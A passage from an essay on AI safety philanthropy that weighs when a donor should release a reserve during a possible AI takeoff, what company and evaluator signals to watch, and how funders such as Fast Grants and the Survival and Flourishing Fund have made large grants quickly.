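Suppose the donor sees a 70 per cent chance that the warning period lasts at least three months, 45 per cent that it lasts at least six months, 25 per cent at least a year and 10 per cent at least two years. If a dollar used in time does six times as much good as a dollar granted today, and a leftover dollar does none, the donor should keep holding money until *P* falls to 17 per cent, which justifies a reserve for one year but not two. If a dollar used in time does only three times as much good, the limit is 33 per cent and the donor should stop at six months. If a leftover dollar also does as much good as 38 cents granted today, that limit falls to 24 per cent, just low enough to justify the full year.

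These are totals for the whole field, so a single donor has to subtract what others will have ready. Until Anthropic's founders can sell most of their shares, a donor with cash may have to cover part of the first months. A fifth of what the field could use in three months is $250 million. Once other donors can sell their shares, they could fill a $5 billion reserve many times over, and the donor with $1 billion could safely hold less in reserve.

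### Signals from inside the AI companies

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that benchmark scores are the easiest evidence to collect and the least informative. Scores on each test rise until they level off near the maximum, and then a harder test replaces it. Even perfect scores on the current tests wouldn't convince her that a model could take over the world. Companies also like to announce how much of their code AI writes, but she would rather know what share of code changes AI systems both write and review, because requiring people to approve everything limits how fast research can go. The clearest sign of a takeoff would be researchers making discoveries faster, but it would come very late.

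OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report, counted 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work in the company's research organisation in mid-August. A second OpenAI report with the same title, published in November (2026), estimated that agents had completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models to users, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

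Counts of the hours agents work or the tasks they complete can rise much faster than research progresses. If the rule had been to release a reserve once agents worked more hours than people, it would have been released last summer. Yet OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal part of what its agents wrote, and that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. It also expects the work that agents can't do to take up more of its researchers' time, and computing power may become a tighter limit. These counts could also give no warning of a real takeoff that began with one unusually good idea for training models.

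Google's October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI had automated some components, but people remained involved. A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

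The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The article uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug the next models, which can happen while the overall pace stays steady. A company can also release models more often without improving them any faster. The pace may have changed since October, but a donor would need a new measurement to know, and an interview with the head of a company that sells AI is a poor substitute for one.

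Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the companies' own data should make people expect a slower takeoff. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares that data with forecasts based on the work of METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. One extrapolation implied that by September, the best AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. By Naam's figures, the equivalent length for real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

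That is a large gap, though some of it may come from how the companies count. Researchers sometimes give agents vague or impossible tasks, which lowers the success rate on real work but not on a well-designed test. Critics also told Naam that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two. His comparison is still a good reason not to release a reserve on a benchmark trend alone.

### What the companies keep to themselves

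A company could see its own research speeding up for months before outsiders knew. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that companies publish test results when they release a product, so outsiders can't learn from them about a better model that only staff can use. She would like every company to publish its best internal scores every three months, whether or not it has released anything.

On 7 August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted the model to more secure computers. Its report on this came out on 6 September. A funder who learned of the evidence only from the report would have been 30 days late, a third of a three-month warning period.

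Anthropic has published less. Naam writes that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that its models were speeding up AI progress, but that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence before publishing. He adds that Anthropic expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. A donor would want to see the missing evidence, and may be able to fund evaluators who can negotiate better terms.

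News of a takeoff might also leak. Cotra thinks rumours at San Francisco parties couldn't persuade policymakers in Washington or Brussels to do anything costly. But a funder doesn't have to convince the public before it pays for research, so it can act on weaker evidence than a government can. People in a small social circle repeat one another, though, so five rumours may all come from the same engineer.

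Forecasts can partly make up for missing data. Cotra's foundation funded a panel of 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and skilled forecasters who regularly answer detailed questions about the next six months, the next year and the next five years. A sudden shift in their answers would be worth noticing, but Todd found that nearly all forecasts had been too slow over the past 18 months, so a release rule based only on the panel would probably trigger too late.

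### Whether grantees are getting faster

A funder also needs to know whether AI labour can do the work it wants to pay for. This may vary by grantee, since AI might be good at Redwood's experiments and poor at a policy group's meetings. The best evidence would come from trials. For example, a funder could choose 20 of its 40 research projects at random, give them generous model access for three months, and have reviewers compare the results without knowing which projects had the access. Asking grantees how much AI speeds them up is cheaper but much less reliable.

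Grantees can fall behind AI companies for reasons unrelated to how good AI is. They use released models, which may be months older than the best internal ones, and many have nobody free to redesign their work. The funder's staff may notice AI's progress even later. Cotra worries about a period in which AI is excellent at mathematics and technical safety research but still makes terrible mistakes in choosing grants. The people in charge of the reserve would then be unable to tell from their own work that it was time to spend it.

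If grantees are speeding up but AI research as a whole is not, the funder can buy them more AI labour and leave most of the reserve alone. If AI research is speeding up but the grantees are not, more AI labour will do little good, and the reserve would be better spent on experienced people who can work on the problem immediately and on attempts to slow the takeoff.

### The cost of a false alarm and of a missed one

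In this invented example, a donor with a $500 million reserve sees signs of a takeoff. As in an earlier example, it can spend $120 million a month if it can buy AI labour. If the signs are real, the warning period will last six months, and each dollar spent during it will do as much good as $5 of today's grants. If the alarm is false, money spent in response will do half as much good as today's grants because the donor will have spent it in a hurry. If the donor keeps its reserve through a false alarm, it has a 60 per cent chance of recognising the real takeoff later. If it misses that takeoff, each dollar will be worth 38 cents.

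The table gives the good done in millions of dollars' worth of today's grants.

| Donor's choice | The takeoff is real | The alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Commit the whole reserve at once | 2,500 | 250 |
| Spend $120 million a month, and stop after two months if the alarm is false | 2,500 | 940 |
| Hold the whole reserve | 190 | 1,576 |

Committing everything at once is better than holding everything if the chance that the takeoff is real is above 36 per cent, while spending month by month is better than holding if that chance is above 22 per cent. The donor should therefore start spending long before it feels sure. It loses nothing by spending month by month instead of all at once, because the field couldn't have used the money any faster.

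The more likely the donor is to recognise a later takeoff, the more evidence it should demand before committing everything. With a 90 per cent chance of recognising one, the threshold for committing everything is 47 per cent; with a 30 per cent chance, it falls to 22 per cent. Secrecy at the companies is thus a reason to act on weaker signs, since the next warning may be no clearer than this one.

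A small reserve also gives the donor more time to decide. In a six-month warning period, the donor could check the evidence for almost eight weeks and still spend all $500 million. In a three-month period, each month of checking leaves another $120 million unspent and loses as much good as about $550 million of today's grants would do.

### Raising spending in steps

The table assumes that the donor can start spending $120 million a month immediately, a jump that Carol N doubts funders can make well. Suppose a funder can at most double its spending each month, up to $120 million. A funder that was spending $20 million a month before the warning could spend $40 million, $80 million and $120 million in the next three months, or $240 million in all. A funder that was already spending $60 million a month could spend $360 million over the same period.

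Cotra gave 80,000 Hours much the same advice for AI companies. She said that plans requiring a large company to change direction abruptly face major obstacles, and she hoped the companies would increase the share of AI labour they use for safety on some kind of schedule.

A donor could turn this into a written plan for its $500 million. The thresholds and amounts below are invented.

| Evidence | Spending from the reserve |
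|---|---|
| In trials, some grantees gain more from model access than from hiring | $5 million a month |
| Two companies, or one independent evaluator, find AI research running 1.5 times as fast as a year earlier | $30 million a month |
| The same kind of evidence shows research running twice as fast | $120 million a month |
| Six months pass without any further speed-up | Back down one step |

The last row makes the early steps reversible. A donor that spends $5 million a month for a year because of a false alarm still has 88 per cent of its reserve, and probably knows much more about using AI labour. The plan's main weakness is that a very sudden takeoff could go through all the steps in a few weeks. The donor should therefore be able to skip a step on strong evidence, even if it is unpublished.

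### Whether release should already have begun

By this plan's standards, the donor should probably have started the first step already. AI was greatly speeding up some technical safety researchers' work in 2025, and agents have become much more capable since then.

The evidence for the $30 million step is mixed. Google found no significant acceleration. OpenAI said its tools were "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but didn't quantify the overall effect, and it warned that the pace of progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of activity. METR's findings about Anthropic point the other way, but the part that might settle the question isn't public. A donor could reasonably spend more than $5 million a month while investigating, but these signs don't justify releasing most of a reserve.

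The donor may not have long to investigate. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI meets that date, a donor who waits until then to practise spending quickly will have missed more than a year of possible practice.

### Why funders might hesitate

A plan for releasing a reserve only helps if people are willing to follow it. In the interview with Cotra for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin imagined himself running her foundation at the start of an intelligence explosion. He thought he would hesitate for a long time, afraid of spending $10 billion on a false alarm and having nothing to show for it. Cotra found that entirely plausible and added that the foundation's several layers of approval weren't designed for a billion-dollar decision.

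The incentives make this worse. Whoever spends the money on a false alarm will have to explain it publicly, while missing a real alarm is much easier to excuse because the evidence was unclear and other funders waited too. In the example above, a donor who saw a 60 per cent chance of a takeoff would do two and a half times as much good by spending month by month as by holding the reserve, but might still hold it if they were mainly worried about looking foolish.

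Cotra thought the decision would be easier if AI had already transformed the foundation itself. Its staff would know from daily experience how useful the systems were, and they might have the equivalent of 1,000 people working on AI grants instead of 45. This is another argument for using AI labour early, provided the staff can catch the AI's mistakes.

### Endowments that never spend

Outsiders can't tell a reserve from money that its owner will never give away. Reich told Asterisk that even during earlier waves of new wealth, rich people had given away only about 1 to 1.5 per cent a year. He called donor-advised funds a scandal, because donors get the whole tax benefit at once and the companies that manage the funds earn fees for as long as the money stays. A private foundation that earns 7 per cent a year and pays out the required 5 per cent will never run out of money.

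Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, was less worried. His impression was that donor-advised funds pay out around 20 per cent a year on average. Reich replied that the industry doesn't publish figures for individual funds, and that some donors empty theirs within a few years while others leave the money there for life. The average would be 20 per cent if half the money paid out at 40 per cent a year and the other half never moved, so it is a poor guide to what a particular donor will do, especially one with a respectable reason to wait.

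Value drift also becomes more likely the longer the money is saved. At a 5 per cent chance each year, the cumulative chance is 14 per cent over three years, 40 per cent over ten and 64 per cent over twenty. This risk is modest for a donor who expects a takeoff by 2030, but it becomes serious if the takeoff is long delayed. The donor may also be more tempted by a fortune that has grown tenfold in the meantime than by the original sum.

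### Rules, trustees and end dates

Written release rules are the easiest remedy for a board's hesitation. They work best if spending starts automatically when the evidence meets the agreed threshold, and the board has to vote to stop it. A nervous board would then have to take responsibility for waiting. But rules can go out of date quickly. OpenAI plans to change what it reports as its methods improve, so a threshold tied to one of its current figures could become impossible to check. A rule should name several sources of evidence, say what happens if one disappears, and expire after a year unless the board renews it.

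The rules also have to define what counts as spending. Reich pointed out to Asterisk that the OpenAI Foundation could legally meet its pledge to give away $1 billion this year by moving much of the money into a donor-advised fund. Berger suspected that the foundation would say it wasn't allowed to do that. A donor can avoid this problem by counting money as spent only when it reaches the people doing the work or pays for AI labour they are using.

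Outside trustees may find it easier to spend the reserve because the money isn't theirs. They could also sign confidentiality agreements and see evidence that companies won't publish. But people who understand AI research well enough to judge that evidence often own shares in the companies or have friends who work there. Having three trustees, at least one without such ties, and letting any two approve spending would limit this problem without making decisions very slow.

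An end date stops a fund from holding its reserve forever, but a takeoff could begin just after the money runs out. A gentler rule would require the fund to pay out at least 20 per cent of what remains each year if no warning has come. At that minimum rate, and without investment growth, about a third of the money would be left after five years and about a tenth after ten. The fund would still have something for a late takeoff, when more donors should be able to help.

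Transferring the money irrevocably to an independent foundation, as Forethought suggests, protects it against changes in the donor's values. It also stops the donor from correcting a mistake, such as a constitution that commits the foundation to a line of research that has since failed. The trustees' values may change too, or they may become attached to the foundation and find reasons to preserve it. A transfer without an end date could therefore make the money less likely ever to be spent. A donor who is unsure could transfer only the $250 million that might be needed in the first three months of a warning and keep control of the rest. The donor's doubts could then delay only the later grants.

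## Making large grants within days or weeks

After a funder's trustees vote to release $250 million, the funder still has to find people who can use it, agree terms with them and send the money. If that takes three months and the warning period lasts three months, the reserve achieves nothing. In the earlier example, each month of delay leaves another $120 million unspent. Rapid-response grantmaking means deciding and paying grants within days or weeks, and few funders have practiced it.

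### How long a grant takes now

People who apply for AI safety grants commonly report waiting three to six months for a decision. According to *Grantmaking Process* by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, a typical investigation takes one to three months, and a complex or multi-year one usually takes four to six. Approval often takes another week or two. In 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for individuals and American nonprofits, 50 days for American universities and 76 days for foreign ones. In total, a simple grant to an American nonprofit therefore takes roughly two to four months, and a complex grant to a foreign university takes roughly seven to nine.

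Coefficient's funding partners have paid more than 99.5 per cent of the grants its leaders conditionally approved, so the wait between approval and payment hardly ever changes the outcome. In an emergency, a funder could promise to cover a trusted grantee's costs from the day of approval. At that rate, the expected loss on $100 million of grants would be less than $500,000, and most grantees could start at least three weeks sooner.

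Smaller funders aren't always quicker. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported early AI safety projects, made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, its median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, but the mean over its whole history was 54 days because a few applicants waited a very long time. EA Funds closed it in 2026 and started a successor with full-time staff, but declined to promise response times until it was sure it could meet them.

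Much of the delay comes from a shortage of grantmakers. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimated that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money usually goes unspent for another year. At those rates, a funder would need between 14 and 48 grantmakers to grant $120 million a month.

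One commenter, who had worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. Temporary staff there grant millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation, and the commenter could name five organisations able to absorb another $10 million. Coefficient replied that answering applications takes far less time than finding a founder for an organisation that doesn't exist yet. A funder in a hurry could start with the five organisations, but giving each $10 million would account for less than two weeks of spending at $120 million a month.

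### Fast Grants

The best-known attempt at emergency grantmaking is Fast Grants, which the economist Tyler Cowen, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the scientist Patrick Hsu launched in April 2020 to fund COVID-19 research, about ten days after having the idea. As they explain in *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (a16z, 2021), scientists could fill in the form in under half an hour, and the founders aimed to decide within 48 hours and pay a few days later. They met the 48-hour target in the first round, but later rounds took up to two weeks, often because reviewers had to check earlier results.

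By the end of 2020 the founders had raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants. Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, assessed more than 6,000 applications. Each reviewer spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours, so an application got four to eight minutes of reviewing on average. At least three people reviewed every application that won a grant, but it could be funded if only one or two of them were enthusiastic. The founders doubt that more reviewing time would have changed many decisions, though only a follow-up of the rejected applicants could test that.

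In a later survey of Fast Grants recipients, 64 per cent said their work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and another 32 per cent said the grant had sped it up by a few months. The founders, however, suspect that most of the scientists would eventually have found the money elsewhere. They think some quite important work happened about six months sooner, but they don't think the grants affected when vaccines arrived.

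Money did not remove every delay. Fast Grants paid for several trials of existing drugs, but very few took place, usually because university review boards were slow to approve them. An AI safety funder could face similar delays from a university's contracts office, or from an AI company's security team when researchers need access to an unreleased model. It would help to identify these delays before a warning, since a funder can't speed up another institution's approvals.

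Fast Grants differs from grantmaking during a takeoff in some important ways. Only scientists who already ran a laboratory or research programme and were working on COVID-19 could apply. They had staff, equipment and a plan, while many of the people an AI safety funder would want to pay might have none of these. Fast Grants also operated on a much smaller scale. Its average grant was about $190,000, so a funder would have to make more than 600 such grants a month to spend $120 million a month. At that rate, all the money Fast Grants raised in 2020 would last less than two weeks.

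Letting one enthusiast approve a grant also needs to change. If the grant funds a useless virus study, the funder loses the money it spent. But a careless grant to build dangerous AI systems for testing could do serious harm, and so could one that turns legislators against the whole field. Such projects should need at least one more person's agreement, even when the funder is in a hurry.

### The emergency grants after FTX

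Before FTX collapsed in November 2022, its philanthropic arm, the Future Fund (2022), was testing new ways to give away large sums. After the collapse, hundreds of people lost grants they had been promised, or feared they would have to return money they had already received. Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development* describes one charity, the Rajalakshmi Children Foundation, that had expected several years of support but had heard nothing from its funder and was scrambling to find other donors.

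Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, invited people in its fields to apply for replacement funding. Its announcement, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, set a target of answering within six weeks, or sooner for urgent cases. One applicant reported that the form's instructions were to attach what they had already sent to the Future Fund and write nothing new. This saved applicants time and gave the grantmakers a finished proposal to judge.

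Cotra had worked at the foundation for six years without leading a grant. She told 80,000 Hours that she then made 50 in about six weeks, too quickly to look into any of them in much depth. Her case suggests that a researcher who knows a field well can start making emergency grants almost immediately. But she was mostly funding existing plans, and another funder had already chosen many of the people. A takeoff would require new projects and much larger budgets.

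The sums were also small. Cotra estimated in Open Philanthropy's *New roles on my team* that the foundation had recommended about $25 million for technical AI safety in all of 2022. Even if all of that had been emergency money, it would have covered only about six days of spending at $120 million a month. Open Philanthropy lists $753,162 for individuals who needed help changing careers, but this was only one part of the effort, and there seems to be no public total. There is also no assessment of how the 50 grants turned out, so the case is good evidence of how quickly grants can be made but almost no evidence of how good those grants are.

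During the same weeks, Open Philanthropy paused most of its other new commitments in these fields because it had less money available and needed to decide how good a project now had to be. It still made grants that were urgent and clearly good enough, and it had lifted the pause by about the end of December. A funder opening a large reserve could suddenly afford weaker projects, but it might take just as long to decide how far to lower its standard. It can avoid that delay by writing down in advance how far the standard should fall at each level of spending.

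### Letting one person decide

A committee is slow partly because its members have to agree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund avoids this by letting about 40 people each recommend grants from their own budget, typically $400,000. Together they have roughly $20 million, all from the investor Jaan Tallinn. According to the fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, one of these people can approve a grant as soon as a week after the request, though the fund doesn't promise a deadline.

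Other reviewers judge each grant after it is made, in the fund's next regular round, and their verdict raises or lowers the budget of whoever recommended it. In the fund's example, a person with a $200,000 budget recommends a $50,000 grant, leaving $150,000. Reviewers later value the grant at $33,000 on their scale, and Tallinn has provided enough money to pay three times the assessed value. This adds $99,000 to the person's budget, bringing it to $249,000. If the reviewers had valued the grant at $10,000, the new budget would have been $180,000.

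Reviewing grants after they are made, then adjusting each grantmaker's budget, rewards good judgement without making applicants wait. But the next regular round may be months away, and a three-month warning period could end before anyone's budget changed, so during a takeoff reviewers would have to check a sample of grants every week. Grantmakers might also choose grants they expect the reviewers to like, which would undo some of the benefit of having 40 people decide independently.

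Manifund's regranting programme similarly gives chosen individuals budgets to spend on projects they find themselves. Manifund reasons that a grantee who knows a month earlier that money is coming can often start hiring a month earlier. The programme's $5.2 million to date would last less than two days at $120 million a month, so individual budgets would have to be far larger in a takeoff. With budgets of $500,000 each, a funder would need 240 people to distribute one month's money.

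A quick decision also helps little if the payment is slow. An applicant to Lightspeed Grants, another programme built for speed, got an answer within a week but was still waiting for the money two months later.

### Preparing to pay

These cases suggest that funders move fastest when they have already made most of the decisions. The plan below is for the donor with a $500 million reserve. The amounts are invented and total $120 million in the first month.

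| When | What the donor pays for | Amount | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three days | More model access for existing grantees | $60 million | Contracts with AI companies |
| First week | Agreed increases in existing grants | $30 million | Grant agreements with a second, larger budget |
| Weeks two and three | Grants that individuals choose | $20 million | Trained people with their own budgets |
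| Week four | New organisations and unusual projects | $10 million | Grantmakers and lawyers on call |

The grants in the first two rows account for three-quarters of the money and need almost no new judgement, but they depend on knowing the grantees well. In 2023 Cotra said that good coverage of a field would involve real relationships with the most promising 5 to 30 per cent of people and groups, a reliable way to hear about newcomers, time to consider most of them, and time to review what large grants had achieved. Her team, which until that month had consisted only of her, fell far short of this.

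A donor could keep a list of perhaps 60 organisations and update it every six months. Each entry would include completed legal checks, bank details, and the organisation's plans for twice and five times its present budget. Coefficient already asks applicants how they would use grants of different sizes. The donor would need to ask again at each update because the answers go out of date.

A standing grant turns such a plan into a contract. For example, a testing group might receive $2 million a year, with another $6 million due within five days if the donor announces that its release signal has occurred. The group can then arrange contractors and computing in advance. It also has a reason to keep its larger plan realistic, because it may have to carry out that plan at short notice.

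Contracts for model access should fix a maximum price and let the donor assign its share to any grantee on the list. They should cover at least two companies, since one might withdraw its best model or lose computing power to a government order. The donor should also make small purchases through these contracts in ordinary months to find any problems before the takeoff, such as a spending limit of $10,000 a day on a grantee's account.

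Staff on call can come from research groups, universities and other funders, as long as they have practised together. But extra people do not always save time. Cotra later ran a $25 million programme for tests of AI agents, with several colleagues helping part-time, and told 80,000 Hours that she might have got through the grants faster alone. The programme told applicants in detail what a good test would look like, which would also be useful in an emergency. A donor could write ten similarly detailed calls for proposals now and publish the relevant ones on the day of a warning.

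Initial applications can be very short. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* asked for 300 words and aimed to reply within two weeks. That reply was only an invitation to write a full proposal, so an emergency version would have to let reviewers fund the best applications straight away.

Rehearsals would show whether any of this works. Twice a year, the donor could announce an imaginary signal without warning and give the team two weeks to make $5 million in real grants. The team would record how long each step took, from selling shares to the money reaching a grantee's account. People who had no part in the decisions could then compare the grants with ordinary ones of the same size. If the fast grants were nearly as good, the donor could simplify its ordinary process too.

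### Choosing legal forms in advance

A donation of $10 million to a project may be easy or impossible to make, depending on what kind of entity holds the money. The table outlines the usual position in the United States, but a donor would need a lawyer to check any particular plan.

| Who holds the money | What it can pay for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Donor-advised fund | Grants to charities | Cannot support candidates; the charities can do only limited lobbying |
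| Private foundation | Grants for charitable work | Cannot fund political campaigns; tight restrictions on lobbying |
| 501(c)(4) organisation, a nonprofit that can campaign for laws | Lobbying without the limit that applies to charities | Donors get no tax deduction for their gifts |
| Ordinary company | Investments, purchases of computing, payments to other companies | Money put into it is not a charitable gift |

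Large funders therefore use several legal structures at once. The Survival and Flourishing Fund pays charities mainly through a donor-advised fund and uses a separate corporation for some grants, such as those to for-profit companies. Most of Coefficient Giving's staff work for a company that generally doesn't pay grants itself, but recommends them to Coefficient's own grantmaking body or to outside partners, including a private foundation and two sponsors of donor-advised funds. These arrangements let Coefficient support universities, individuals, foreign charities, lobbying projects, and companies doing work with a charitable purpose. The less common types of recipient often have to file reports that an American charity doesn't.

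Each outside partner does its own legal checks before paying. Coefficient expects these to take a few weeks for a simple grant to an established organisation, which fits its 22-day median. If money had to pass through two partners, one after the other, the donor might lose six weeks, or half of a three-month warning period. Once money is in a donor-advised fund, no transfer can free it for election spending.

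The donor should therefore divide the money before the warning. Of the $250 million it might need in the first three months, it could keep $150 million in a foundation or donor-advised fund, $70 million in a company that buys model access, and $30 million in its own name for political work. The political money can go to lobbying groups and independent campaigns more easily than to candidates, because US law caps direct gifts to a candidate's campaign at about $7,000 per donor. Recruiting a thousand small donors takes much longer than writing one large cheque, so it has to start before the warning.

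### When fast grants go wrong

Skipping checks increases the risk of fraud, but a funder can tolerate a surprising amount of it. In a three-month warning period, the donor could place $360 million if it started at once, or $240 million if it spent the first month investigating. Starting at once gets more money to real projects unless fraud and waste take more than a third of it, so the investigation would have to be extremely good at catching bad grants to justify the delay.

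Fast Grants received 4,000 serious applications in its first week and virtually no spam. A funder today shouldn't expect the same, because anyone can use AI to write hundreds of convincing proposals in an afternoon. The funder can limit large payments to organisations on its list and give unfamiliar applicants a small first instalment. It can also ask for a video call with the people who will do the work, though AI is making such calls easier to fake.

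The funder can also fail, and researchers who remember FTX's collapse may hesitate to leave a job for an emergency project. A funder could reassure them by placing a year's salary in an account that its creditors can't reach, and by guaranteeing the salary even if the alarm is false.

Funders responding to the same signal are likely to think of the same famous organisations. One that needs $10 million could receive $40 million within a week, while a less well-known group gets nothing. This already happens on a smaller scale. In its exchange with the temporary grantmaker, Coefficient Giving suggested that some groups that seemed short of money might recently have won a large grant that few people knew about. The Survival and Flourishing Fund deals with overlap in its own budget by subtracting a fast grant from whatever the organisation wins in the next regular round. Funders could manage overlap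 with each other through a shared list of payments, updated daily, and a clause sending any surplus to the next organisation on the list.

If a grantee can't hire, the donor's reserve will sit unspent in the grantee's bank account instead. The donor should track how much each grantee has spent rather than how much it has received, and pay again only when the first instalment is nearly gone. Some grantees could spend the money on AI labour or borrow staff from a university for six months. If neither is possible, a smaller grant is better.

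The donor may also be unable to sell its shares if they are still under a lock-up when the warning comes. A bank might lend against them, but probably on poor terms if markets are falling. If another funder will pay first and be repaid later, both sides need to sign an agreement beforehand that states who bears the loss if the shares fall by half.

### The cost of staying ready

Suppose the donor employs ten extra people at $300,000 a year each and spends another $3 million a year on contracts, software and unused computing. The total of $6 million a year is 1.2 per cent of a $500 million reserve. On the earlier assumptions, if this preparation lets the donor start paying one month sooner in a three-month warning period, it does as much good as about $550 million of today's grants. Three years of preparation would cost $18 million, which would be well spent if the chance of such a warning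 in that time were above roughly 3 per cent.

The true cost is lower because the staff would be making ordinary grants in the meantime. A donor giving away $156 million a year, as Dickens's method suggested in an earlier example, would need about five grantmakers if each moved $30 million. These grantmakers would get to know the organisations that might later need much more money. Any plan that stops ordinary grants to save for a takeoff has a serious weakness, since it would leave the donor with the largest possible reserve and nobody with recent experience of spending it.

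People at the Mercatus Center, which hosted Fast Grants, had already built a system for making quick grants in other fields. This is partly why Fast Grants spent under 3 per cent on overheads there. The Fast Grants website, *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*, cites an American research committee of the Second World War that could review a project within a week and authorise it the next day. Most public funders no longer worked that quickly, if they ever had. *On your marks, get set, fund! Rapid responses to the Covid-19 pandemic*, a study of seven national research funders, found that many of them had never provided emergency funding as broad as their pandemic response.

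Regular practice also gives the donor a better estimate of how long grants take to pay, which helps it decide how much to hold. If the last rehearsal took five weeks from signal to payment, the donor should subtract five weeks from every warning period it plans for. A two-week warning would then be too short for anything except grants and contracts that pay out automatically.
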